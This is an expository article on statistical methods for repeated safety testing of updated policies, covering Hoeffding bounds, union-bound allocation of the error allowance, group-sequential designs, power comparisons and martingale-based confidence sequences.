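# Confidence sequences and per-step union bounds in repeated safety testing

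## What goes wrong when a safety test is repeated

Confidence sequences and union bounds are statistical methods for limiting the risk of error when someone runs a test many times. They are needed when a system keeps changing after its release, such as a recommendation engine that relearns its choices every week or a robot that adjusts its controller as it gathers experience. Each new version has to pass a safety test before it takes over, and each test has a small chance of passing a version that should have failed. Over a long series, those chances add up. A tester can divide the permitted error among the tests, relying on the union bound (the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities). Alternatively, the tester can use a confidence sequence, a single bound that holds at every sample size at once. With either method, the tester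 can claim less for a system than a one-off test on the same data would have allowed.

### A single test

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The policy already in use is the baseline, and a candidate is a new policy, model or configuration proposed as its replacement. Each trial of a policy yields a reward, a number that measures how well the policy did. The policy's expected reward is the average over all the trials it could face. Nobody ever observes this average, so the tester has to rely on the mean reward from n trials, which may be higher by luck.

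To allow for luck, the tester calculates a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the policy's true expected reward with probability at most δ. The error allowance δ is the permitted probability of this error, and here it covers one test. The bound is called the certified reward, the value that the tester may claim for the policy. The candidate passes the safety test and replaces the baseline if its certified reward reaches a required value, usually the baseline's expected reward. Otherwise the baseline stays.

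The simplest bound of this sort comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trials are independent, the sample mean exceeds the expected reward by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

certified reward = sample mean − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Suppose the baseline's reward is 0.70 and a candidate averages 0.74 over 1,000 trials. With δ = 0.05, the deduction is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039, so the certified reward is 0.701 and the candidate just passes. With the same average over 500 trials, the deduction would be 0.055 and the certified reward 0.685, so the candidate would fail. Halving the deduction requires four times as many trials. But cutting δ to a tenth increases the deduction by only a third, so dividing an error allowance among many tests increases the deduction less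 than one might expect.

The formula holds only if n is fixed in advance and the test data played no part in choosing the candidate. The second condition is easy to break when a learning algorithm chooses the candidate. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) designed a method for reinforcement learning (training policies by trial and reward) that meets this condition. The user specifies a required performance and a δ, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found". The probability that it returns a policy below the requirement is at most δ. Their data came from policies other than the one under test, so they had to reweight the rewards and use a different bound from Hoeffding's, but the final comparison is the same.

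Thomas and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that tests two policies on all the data and returns one that passes. Each test can pass a bad policy with probability δ, so the algorithm can err with probability 2δ. This is the multiple-comparisons problem, and it gets worse in a real search, which considers far more than two policies. They avoid it by splitting the data before the search begins. The algorithm can compare any number of policies on a training set containing one fifth of the data. It then selects one candidate and tests it once on the remaining four fifths. Because the test data had no influence on the choice, the bound applies as if the candidate had been chosen before any data was collected.

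The protection holds for only one test. A developer who uses a candidate's failure to adjust it and then tests it again on the same data has turned the test set into a training set.

### Looking again at the same data

A tester can also check the same candidate repeatedly as trials accumulate. The tester calculates the bound after 100 trials, finds it too low, collects another 100 and calculates again. Each check that could lead to a decision is called a look. Each bound is valid on its own, but accepting the candidate at the first look that passes raises the chance of a false pass, because a lucky streak at any one look is enough to cause it.

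Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, simulated the effect using draws that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives a true mean of zero. They calculated 95% intervals over the course of 100,000 draws and repeated this 10,000 times to see how often an interval had missed the true mean at least once so far. Two of the methods they plotted were fixed-sample intervals, one from Hoeffding's inequality and one from the normal approximation. Neither kept its error rate to 5% when errors were counted this way. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) concludes from the same plot that the cumulative error of such intervals grows to 1 if monitoring never ends.

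A fixed-sample interval narrows in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of draws so far. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the running mean's largest deviations from the true mean shrink slightly more slowly, in proportion to √((log log t)/t). The running mean therefore eventually deviates by more than the interval allows, however generous the interval is. Hoeffding's bound is generous enough to delay this error, but not to prevent it. For a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, it subtracts about 2.45 standard errors from the running mean, and the actual chance of error at a single large-sample look is near 0.7% even though δ is 5%.

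Medical statisticians have measured this problem in clinical trials, where doctors test the data repeatedly to learn as early as possible whether a treatment works. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated, for binomial, normal and exponential data, how likely a trial is to produce a nominally significant result at least once in its first 50 tests. They found that the false-positive rate rises noticeably even without a very large number of tests. McPherson explained the problem to clinicians in a two-page note in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts the note's main example, in which ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%.

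*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a longer list of error rates for two equally good treatments, assuming a normally distributed response and equally spaced looks. For comparison, *Statistical Inference* (2016) derives a probability of 1 − (1 − α)^m that at least one of m independent tests, which share no data, gives a false positive when each has false-positive probability α.

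| Number of tests at the 5% level | Repeated looks at one growing data set (Pocock) | Independent tests on separate data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically 100% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

Both columns end at the same value, but error accumulates much more slowly when the looks share data. A look after 200 patients shares 190 of them with the look after 190, so it adds little new opportunity for error, while a test on separate data adds a full one. Repeated looks can therefore use a less strict threshold. Pocock calculated that ten looks stay within 5% overall if each uses a threshold of 1.06%, while ten independent tests need a threshold of about 0.5% each.

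His figures count errors in both directions, but only false passes matter in a safety test, so the pattern applies here even though the exact percentages don't. The same pattern appears in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), which simulated a school trial that grew from 10 to 1,000 pupils per group. With 100 looks at the data, the false-positive rate was 37.6% over 20,000 repetitions. The paper also warns that unadjusted testing has no fixed false-positive rate, because the rate depends on the number of looks and how far apart they are.

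Adding a sensible-looking precaution does not fix the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on the online experiments known as A/B tests, examined users who stop only if the result is significant at 5% and they have enough data according to a standard sample-size calculation based on the effect seen so far. After 10,000 observations, their error rate was still more than double the nominal 5%.

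### Three kinds of repetition

"Repeating the test" can mean several things, and the right correction depends on which of them is going on.

In the case just described, a tester looks many times at one policy's accumulating data. The candidate and the quantity to estimate stay the same, and only the sample grows. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) gives the example of an experiment on the Netflix sign-up page, where a manager watches the results as they arrive and wants to be free to stop at once if the new page is driving customers away. A confidence sequence suits this situation well because successive looks share much of their data, so a single bound can cover all of them without being much wider.

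Testing a new candidate in each round is a different problem from testing the same candidate repeatedly. A round is one test of one candidate, ending in acceptance or rejection. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, describe systems at Adobe that choose which advertisement to show a visitor, and whose operators would like to update the policy at fixed intervals. If one policy is tested in March and another in April, each has its own expected reward, and a bound on the first does not apply to the second. Each round therefore adds another opportunity for a false pass. To keep the whole series within one error allowance, the tester still has to divide that allowance among the rounds.

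In the remaining case, many actions are judged from one shared model. For example, a robot might learn a single model of how its surroundings respond and use it before every movement to work out which actions are safe. It may make thousands of these judgements in an hour, but they share a source of error: if the model has the friction of the floor wrong, many of them fail together. The natural target for the guarantee is therefore the model. If the tester can show that all the model's error margins hold at once with probability 1 − δ, then every judgement that follows from those margins holds too, with no further correction for each action.

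A simulation in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) gives some idea of how much such dependence matters, although it concerns risk profiles and not a robot's actions. It placed 40 profiles exactly on a decision boundary and counted how often at least one ordinary 95% interval excluded that boundary. At a single look this happened in 18.9% of runs, compared with about 87% if the 40 intervals had been independent. Inspecting the same profiles at 20 looks raised the figure to 76.2%, so repeating a test across both profiles and looks can be bad even when either kind of repetition is tolerable alone.

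In practice, it is common to test new candidates and to test repeatedly on growing data at the same time. Daedalus, the repeated version of the algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, does both. It searches for a new candidate in every round but empties its test set only after accepting a policy. After a failed round, it adds fresh data to the old and tests again, possibly with a candidate very close to the last one.

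### What the error allowance covers

A claim of "95% confidence" is incomplete without a definition of what the other 5% covers. L(t) is the certified reward after t trials, and μ is the candidate's true expected reward.

A per-look guarantee means that for each t separately, the probability that L(t) exceeds μ is at most δ. Hoeffding's bound gives only this guarantee. A per-candidate guarantee means that the probability that L(t) exceeds μ for at least one t is at most δ, so the tester can look as often as they like and stop at any time. A whole-run guarantee means that the probability of accepting even one candidate below the requirement, at any look in any round, is at most δ.

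When a tester looks at the results repeatedly, an error at any look counts as a failure of the whole procedure. In a simulation of survey experiments, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) inspected the results after every 50 respondents, up to 2,500, and recorded a failure if the interval missed the truth at one or more inspections. The resulting failure rate is at least as high as the error rate at any single inspection, so a tester who looks fifty times but reports the single-look rate may understate the procedure's error rate.

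Specialists have made mistakes in extending a guarantee from one candidate to a whole run. Thomas and colleagues correctly stated that in each round, the probability that Daedalus accepts a policy below the requirement is at most δ. They then added that the probability of at least one such acceptance over k rounds is at most 2δ, whatever the value of k. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) changes this limit to kδ, the union bound. With δ = 0.05, the limit for ten rounds is then 50% instead of the original 10%, and at twenty rounds it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Thomas left open whether the slightly smaller limit 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds, since the rounds share training data and are not independent. The difference is small when δ is small. For ten rounds at δ = 0.005, the two formulas give 5% and 4.9%.

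These are upper bounds. A false pass can occur only when a candidate is below the requirement, so a developer whose candidates are mostly improvements will see far fewer errors than kδ. But a tester cannot count on that in advance, because the test is meant to find out which candidates are bad.

The right scope for the guarantee depends on how much harm a false pass can do. An advertiser who can reverse a poor update the next week may accept a guarantee for each candidate, even though some bad updates will probably get through over a few years. If a single bad policy can do irreversible damage, only a guarantee for the whole run addresses the risk.

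## Dividing the error allowance among steps or rounds

Let δ now be the error allowance for a whole run of tests. The tester gives test 1 a share δ₁ of this allowance, test 2 a share δ₂ and so on, and calculates each certified reward with that test's share in place of δ. The shares can be unequal, as long as they add up to no more than δ.

### The union bound and the choice of shares

An error at test k means that the certified reward exceeds the candidate's true expected reward. Whenever an error occurs, the number of errors is at least one, so

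P(at least one error) ≤ expected number of errors = P(error at test 1) + P(error at test 2) + … ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … ≤ δ.

This proves the union bound without assuming independence, so the tests can share some or all of their data. The proof also works for an infinite series of tests.

The union bound is easy to apply when nobody knows how the tests depend on one another. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses it to check whether a forecasting system's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. One version of the check runs ten tests at the 5% level on the same sample. If the tests were independent, a well-calibrated system would fail at least one of them 40% of the time. Because they share data, the rate is somewhat lower, but the exact figure is hard to calculate. Running each test at 0.5% keeps the rate at or below 5%, however the tests depend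 on one another. The error here is a false rejection rather than a false pass, but the arithmetic is the same.

If the tester knows that there will be K tests, the usual choice is to give each an equal share of δ/K (the Bonferroni correction). If the number is unknown, equal shares won't work, because any fixed amount eventually adds up to more than δ. The shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. One option is to give test k the share δ/(k(k+1)). This equals δ(1/k − 1/(k+1)), so neighboring terms partly cancel and the first K shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)), which approaches δ but never reaches it. Another option is 6δ/(π²k²), which adds up to exactly δ over infinitely many tests because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

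The two schedules differ little in practice. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 under one and 0.030 under the other, and the tenth gets 0.00045 and 0.00030. Shares of δ/k would give late tests more, but their total would exceed δ because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Halving the share each time is valid but shrinks it faster than necessary. If the tester checked the results after every trial with shares of δ/2ᵗ, the deduction from the sample mean would never fall below 0.58.

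### What the division costs

Putting the share δ/K into Hoeffding's bound changes ln(1/δ) into ln(K/δ), which is ln(1/δ) + ln K. The deduction from the sample mean after n trials becomes

√( (ln(1/δ) + ln K) / (2n) ).

Now suppose that the tester looks after every trial and sets no limit on the number of trials. The look after trial t gets the share δ/(t(t+1)), and the deduction becomes

√( (ln(1/δ) + ln t + ln(t+1)) / (2t) ), or roughly √( (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln t) / (2t) ).

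The table applies these formulas to the earlier example, in which a candidate averages 0.74 and needs a certified reward of 0.70. The last column assumes the average stays at 0.74 as the trials continue.

| Looks allowed for (δ = 0.05) | Deduction at 1,000 trials | Certified reward | Trials needed to certify 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.701 | 940 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.689 | 1,660 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 0.678 | 2,380 |
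| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.670 | 3,090 |
| One after every trial, without limit | 0.092 | 0.648 | 6,420 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of planned looks adds about 720 trials, so a moderate number of looks is practical. An unlimited series with a look after every trial needs nearly seven times as many trials as a single test, but a tester who can wait longer between looks can avoid most of that increase. With a look after every 100 trials and the kth look receiving a share of δ/(k(k+1)), the tenth look comes at 1,000 trials and its deduction is 0.062, the same as for 100 planned looks.

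In reinforcement learning, this extra logarithm can also change which actions a system takes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) discusses algorithms that add an uncertainty margin to each action's estimated value and take the action with the highest total. In older algorithms such as UCRL2 and UCBVI, the margin is proportional to √((log T)/n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the system has tried that action in that state. If the system stops taking an action, n stays fixed while log T grows, so the margin widens until the system tries the action again, however bad its past results. Dann and colleagues replaced log T with log log n, using a bound that holds at all times. In a brief comparison on randomly generated problems, their algorithm learned significantly faster than a version of UCBVI that differed mainly in this rate.

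### An example from safe learning

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the allowance among candidates and iterations in a single formula. They train a policy on old data so that an operator can later steer it with two numbers, a target for its reward and a target for its safety cost. The policy's actual results can differ from these targets, so their algorithm has to find out by experiment which pairs of targets are safe. It chooses from a finite set Z containing |Z| pairs. After each iteration, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every pair an estimated safety cost and a standard deviation. The confidence interval at iteration j extends α standard deviations either side of the estimate, with

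α = √( 2 log( |Z| j² π² / (6Δ) ) ),

where Δ is the error allowance for the whole run.

A normally distributed quantity lies more than α standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−α²/2). With this α, the bound equals 6Δ/(π²j²|Z|). Iteration j therefore gets a share of 6Δ/(π²j²), divided equally among the |Z| candidates. These bounds sum to Δ over all candidates and iterations. If there are 100 candidates and Δ is 0.05, α is 4.0 at the first iteration and 5.9 at the hundredth. If there were only one candidate and one iteration, the same inequality would give an α of 2.4.

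The formula covers every interval at once, including those for pairs of targets that the algorithm never tries. The algorithm deploys a pair only if the upper end of its interval is within the safety limit, or if the upper end of a neighbour's interval is within the limit after adding a margin for the distance between the two pairs. With probability at least 1 − Δ, every policy it deploys has an expected safety cost within that limit. The guarantee concerns averages, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. It also depends on the model being right and on the algorithm starting from a pair known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues accept that a few unsafe deployments may occur in practice, partly because an accurate Gaussian process is not always feasible. Their theorem on how close the final reward comes to the best available has its own error probability of Δ, so by the union bound the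 probability that either guarantee fails is at most 2Δ.

### Why the bound is loose for looks at one stream

For two tests, the exact probability of an error at either one is P(error at test 1) + P(error at test 2) − P(errors at both). The union bound leaves out the last term, which makes little difference when the tests use separate data. If each test has an error probability of 0.025, the probability of errors at both is about 0.0006, and the union bound overstates the total by only that much.

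When a tester looks repeatedly at one growing data set, errors at nearby looks tend to occur together. Suppose the tester looks after 10,000 trials and again after 10,001. One more reward between 0 and 1 can move the average by at most 0.0001, while the standard error of the average can be as large as 0.005. If the certified reward is too high at the first look, it will therefore almost certainly be too high at the second. The probability of an error at either look is barely greater than at one of them, but the union bound adds the two probabilities as if the errors never occurred together. A tester who uses it after every trial from 10,000 to 11,000 must divide the error allowance among about a thousand looks whose errors largely overlap.

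When each round tests a new candidate on fresh data, no other correction could allow much more error per round than the union bound while giving the same guarantee. The correction can be relaxed much further for repeated looks at a single data stream, and clinical statisticians have developed methods that do this when the number of looks is limited.

### Group-sequential designs

In a group-sequential design, the tester analyses the data after each of several batches and can stop at any of these looks. The test statistic is usually z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The correlation between the z values at two looks is known in advance. It is √(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of trials completed by the earlier and later looks. With five equal batches, the correlation is 0.45 between the first and fifth looks and 0.89 between the fourth and fifth. Given these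 correlations and an approximately normal distribution, a computer can calculate the probability that z crosses at least one of the proposed thresholds. The designer adjusts the thresholds until this probability equals the error allowance.

Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming design, published in 1979, starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the fraction of the planned sample collected so far. An older rule by Haybittle and Peto uses a strict threshold at every look except the last, which uses the ordinary one. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, lists the p-value below which a trial stops at each of five looks. The table adds the union bound for comparison and gives the corresponding z-values in brackets. The figures assume an overall two-sided error of 5%, which corresponds to 2.5%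 for a safety test that counts only false passes.

| Look | Union bound | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 (2.58) | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.000005 (4.56) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 2 | 0.01 (2.58) | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0013 (3.23) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 3 | 0.01 (2.58) | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0085 (2.63) | 0.001 (3.29) |
| 4 | 0.01 (2.58) | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0228 (2.28) | 0.001 (3.29) |
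| 5 | 0.01 (2.58) | 0.0158 (2.41) | 0.0417 (2.04) | 0.05 (1.96) |

Pocock's threshold is more lenient than the union bound at every look, entirely because of the overlap between looks. It is still strict at the end, when most of the data is in. According to lecture slides from SISCER, a summer school in clinical statistics at the University of Washington, this reduces power, and Pocock himself recommends against his procedure. The final threshold in an O'Brien–Fleming trial is nearly the same as in a trial with no early looks, but the trial can stop at the first look only if the effect is very large.

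The Haybittle–Peto thresholds in the table give an overall error rate very slightly above 5%, which the union bound can easily correct. SISCER (2023) describes a modification that keeps the early threshold at 0.001 and adjusts the design with the Bonferroni inequality. Four early looks use at most 0.004, leaving 0.046 of the 0.05 allowance for the fifth.

These designs originally required equally spaced looks. Lan and DeMets removed the requirement in 1983 with the spending function, which sets how much of the error allowance a trial may have used after collecting a given fraction of its maximum sample. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) gives a linear example, in which the cumulative error rises from 0.01 to 0.05 in equal steps over five looks. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) uses a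 quadratic function, which would allow cumulative errors of 0.002, 0.008, 0.018, 0.032 and 0.05 at the same five looks, leaving more of the allowance for later looks.

Under linear spending, each look gets 0.01, as it would under the union bound. However, the 0.01 at the second look covers only trials that first cross the threshold there. Some trials that would have crossed it then have already stopped at the first look, so the second threshold can be loosened to about 0.013. If the tester skips a look, that look's share remains available for later ones.

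### Power compared with confidence sequences

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect, which in a safety test means passing a better candidate. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, by Schultzberg and Ankargren (2023), compares the power of several methods in simulated online experiments. The paper uses 100,000 simulated experiments per setting, each with two groups of 500 users, normally distributed outcomes and a one-sided error allowance of 5%. The confidence-sequence methods are GAVI, which follows Howard and colleagues, and mSPRT, which several technology companies use. The table shows the power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

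| Method | 14 looks | 28 looks | 56 looks | 500 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, quadratic spending, planned for 500 users per group | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | not run |
| Group-sequential, quadratic spending, planned for 750 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | not run |
| GAVI, tuned for 500 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| mSPRT, tuned for an effect of 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Union bound | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

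A single test at the end would have had power of about 0.93, so allowing early stopping reduced the power of the correctly planned group-sequential design very little. The confidence sequences lost about 20 percentage points of power because they must remain valid however long the experiment lasts, and an experiment that ends at 500 users per group never uses the part of the error allowance that covers later data. Their actual false-positive rate was between 1% and 3%, well under the permitted 5%.

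With 14 looks, the union bound had more power than either confidence sequence, but it fell behind with 28. Because the looks overlap, the bound quickly becomes too conservative as more are added. Its actual false-positive rate was 2% with 14 looks and close to zero with 500. For a safety tester who plans a handful of looks, dividing the allowance equally is a reasonable choice that needs no special software or tuning.

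The advantage of group-sequential tests depends on a good forecast of the maximum sample size. When the plan assumed 250 users per group and the experiment continued to 500, the false-positive rate rose to 7–8%. Overestimating the sample size keeps the false-positive rate within the allowance but reduces power. With a cubic spending function planned for 750 users, which reserves even more of the allowance for the end, power fell to about 0.71, no better than the confidence sequences. A badly tuned confidence sequence also loses power but never exceeds its error allowance. GAVI tuned for 10 users instead of 500 still had a power of 0.57 to 0.63. The simulation assumed a known variance and a fixed upper limit on the sample size, and the comparison would be less favourable to group-sequential tests if an experiment could run indefinitely.

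A simulated clinical trial gave similar results. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) compared an O'Brien–Fleming-type group-sequential design with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that a tester can check at any time. The trial had up to 200 patients per arm, response rates of 30% and 45%, and a one-sided error allowance of 2.5%. The group-sequential design had a power of 87% with five looks and 86% with 20, while the e-process had 69% and 72%. Across the settings tested, the gap in power ranged from less than 2 percentage points for a large, easily detected effect to more than 28 for a small one.

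Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the ranking reverses when the tester looks after every pair of patients, with the group-sequential design falling to 10% power and the e-process rising to 75%. This result is doubtful because the group-sequential design had a false-positive rate of 4.3% in that simulation, so their attempt to recalibrate it to 2.5% failed. Theory also suggests a much smaller effect, since under the normal approximation continuous looking requires a final threshold of about 2.24, compared with 2.145 in their design with 20 looks, and power should stay near 86%.

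Schultzberg and Ankargren point out that the numerical integration in group-sequential designs becomes impractical beyond a few hundred looks. The normal approximation used in these designs can also be poor at early looks, especially when the outcome is rare, as serious failures in a safety test usually are. Neither the e-process in the trial simulation nor a union bound built from Hoeffding's inequality needs this approximation.

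### Common mistakes

Each method's error guarantee holds only if the tester follows the rules used to set its shares or thresholds. If a tester plans ten looks at δ/10 each and then takes two more at the same level, the bound on the total error rises from δ to 1.2δ. An informal check of the results also counts as a look if a good result would have led to acceptance.

The schedule δ/(k(k+1)) allows any number of looks, but Hoeffding's bound requires the sample size at each look to be independent of the results. Suppose a tester watches the running average on a dashboard and takes an official look only when it seems high. This counts as the first look and gets a share of δ/2, but the tester has in effect looked after every trial and picked the most favourable moment. The bound holds if the tester fixes the times beforehand or gives every trial its own share, whether or not anyone looks at it.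 Spending functions have a similar problem, because they allow unplanned looks but their error calculation is no longer exact if a promising result prompts an extra one.

Another mistake is to restart the count. If an allowance of δ = 0.05 is divided as δ/(k(k+1)), the first ten rounds use 0.045 and the first 30 use 0.048. If a developer resets k to 1 after every ten rounds, perhaps because the team or software version has changed, the same 30 rounds use 0.136. Restarting is legitimate only if the developer states that the guarantee covers each block of ten rounds separately.

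Extending the sample after a failed test is probably the most tempting mistake, because collecting more data seems cautious. If a candidate narrowly fails at the planned end, the original test has already used the whole allowance, so another test at the same level adds a second chance of a false pass. The tester can reserve a share of the allowance for an extension in advance. Some designs also permit an unplanned extension. A combination test, for example, calculates a separate result from each stage's new data and merges the results by a rule fixed at the start. Another approach calculates the original design's remaining chance of a false pass, given the data so far, and allows the new stage that much error. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these clinical techniques are formally equivalent to tests that multiply successive pieces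 of evidence and remain valid whenever the tester stops.

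## Building one bound that holds at all times from a martingale

A tester who multiplies successive pieces of evidence is like a gambler who stakes the winnings from each bet on the next. If the bets are no better than fair, the gambler will probably never get rich, however long they play. The tester can use this fact to get a lower bound on a candidate's expected reward that holds simultaneously after every trial. In this section, the error allowance α covers one candidate and every look at its data.

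### A gambler's wealth

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and never goes into debt. Let M(t) be the gambler's wealth after t rounds. If the expected wealth after the next round, given everything that has happened so far, always equals the present wealth, the game is fair and M is a martingale. If the expected wealth is never higher than the present wealth, M is a supermartingale, so the odds can be fair or unfavourable. The gambler can vary the stakes in response to past results, but no staking system gives a positive expected gain.

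Jean Ville proved in his 1939 doctoral thesis that such a gambler has little chance of ever multiplying the initial stake many times over. For any nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1,

P( M(t) ≥ 1/α for at least one t ) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units, even if the game never ends.

To prove Ville's inequality, suppose the gambler quits on first reaching 1/α, and call that round τ. Quitting early cannot turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the gambler's expected wealth after any number of rounds t is still at most 1. If the gambler has quit by then, the wealth is at least 1/α, and otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore

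1 ≥ expected wealth after t rounds ≥ (1/α) × P(τ ≤ t),

which gives P(τ ≤ t) ≤ α. This limit is the same for every t, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α.

Ville's proof counts only the first time the wealth reaches 20, however long it stays above that level, whereas the union bound can count the same run of luck again at every look. The proof adds up the probabilities of first reaching 20 in round 1, in round 2 and so on. Each of these events contributes at least 20 times its probability to the expected wealth, which is 1, so the probabilities add up to at most 1/20.

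Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain how to turn this inequality into a confidence sequence. The tester plays a separate game against every possible value m of the candidate's expected reward, and each trial of the candidate is one round of every game. The game against m must be fair or unfavourable if the true mean is m. If the wealth in that game ever reaches 1/α, the tester rules out m permanently. The values that remain form the confidence set, and the lowest of them is the certified reward. Although there are infinitely many games, the tester doesn't need to correct for their number, because the only possible error is ruling out the true mean, and that depends on the wealth in one game.

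The tester can also stop at any time and for any reason. Howard and colleagues prove that the intervals cover the mean at all times at once with probability 1 − α if and only if they cover it with that probability at every stopping time.

### One bet size gives a straight line

The games still need rules. Start with draws that equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the mean is zero, and let S be the sum of the first t draws. The gambler chooses a positive number λ, the size of the bet, and each draw X multiplies the wealth by exp(λX − λ²/2). With λ = 0.5, a draw of +1 multiplies the wealth by 1.455 and a draw of −1 multiplies it by 0.535. The average of these is 0.995, so the gambler loses about half a per cent per round. The average is below 1 for every λ, because (exp(λ) + exp(−λ))/2 is less than exp(λ²/2). After t draws the wealth is

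exp( λS − λ²t/2 ),

and this exponential process is a supermartingale.

For rewards between 0 and 1, let S be the sum of the differences X − m in the game against m. Hoeffding proved that exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8) has an expected value of at most 1 if the mean is m. The divisor is 8 instead of the 2 used for ±1 draws because a reward in this range has a variance of at most 1/4, while a ±1 draw has a variance of 1. Both cases have the form exp(λS − λ²v/2), where v is t for the ±1 draws and t/4 for the rewards.

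The wealth stays below 1/α as long as

S < ln(1/α)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is a straight line in v. By Ville's inequality, S stays below this line forever with probability at least 1 − α. Dividing by t gives, for rewards between 0 and 1,

certified reward = sample mean − ln(1/α)/(λt) − λ/8.

The tester has to choose λ in advance. The value √(8 ln(1/α)/n) minimizes the deduction after n trials, making it √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), the same as in Hoeffding's bound for a single look. A tester who plans to look after n trials therefore gets a guarantee at all other times without a larger deduction at n. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) derives similar straight-line versions of classical inequalities by Bernstein, Bennett, Freedman and others from a single assumption.

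However, the bound is tight only when the number of trials is near n. With α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, λ is 0.155 and the deduction after 1,000 trials is 0.039. After 100 trials the deduction is 0.213, compared with 0.122 for a Hoeffding bound planned for that sample size. After 10,000 trials it is 0.021, compared with 0.012. The deduction never falls below λ/8, or 0.019, however many trials the tester runs.

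This limit comes from the bet. If the true mean exceeds m by Δ, each trial adds λΔ − λ²/8 to the logarithm of the wealth on average, which is positive only if Δ is greater than λ/8. A gambler who bets λ = 0.155 tends to lose money against any m within 0.019 of the true mean, so more data does not help rule it out. A smaller λ would eventually win against such an m, but too slowly to be much use at 1,000 trials.

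### Averaging over bet sizes

The gambler can also divide the initial unit among many bets, each with its own λ, and let each part grow or shrink separately. The total wealth is still a supermartingale, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If m is wrong, the parts with a suitable λ grow exponentially and soon make up most of the total, while the others can lose only their initial share. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and the resulting confidence sequence is a mixture bound.

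The algebra is simplest if the shares follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ. Averaging exp(λS − λ²v/2) over this distribution gives a total wealth of

√( ρ/(v+ρ) ) × exp( S² / (2(v+ρ)) ).

Setting this equal to 1/α and solving for S gives the boundary

u(v) = √( (v+ρ) ln( (v+ρ)/(α²ρ) ) ).

With probability at least 1 − α, S stays between −u(v) and u(v) forever, so the true mean is always within u(v)/t of the sample mean. For large t this distance shrinks in proportion to √((log t)/t), so it approaches zero, unlike the margin from a straight-line boundary.

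The formula is two-sided because half of the bets have a negative λ and win if the true mean is below m. A safety tester needs only a lower bound. Howard and colleagues point out that the one-sided boundary at level α is nearly identical to the two-sided boundary at level 2α, so a tester with α = 0.05 can put 0.10 into the formula. Some papers, such as *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, print the formula with an extra factor of 4 inside the logarithm. This is the same boundary with ρ = 1 and α/2 in place of α, so it is valid but slightly wider.

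The parameter ρ determines the sample size at which the bound is tightest. A large ρ puts most of the initial unit on small bets, which are best at detecting small differences over long runs. The ratio of u(v) to √v, the largest standard deviation that S could have, has a single minimum. For α = 0.05 the minimum is at v = 8.2ρ, so a tester who expects to decide at a particular v should set ρ to v/8.2. For a lower bound tuned to 1,000 trials, with 0.10 for α in the formula, the divisor is 6.6 and ρ is about 38. The deduction after 1,000 trials is then 0.044, compared with 0.039 for a single look.

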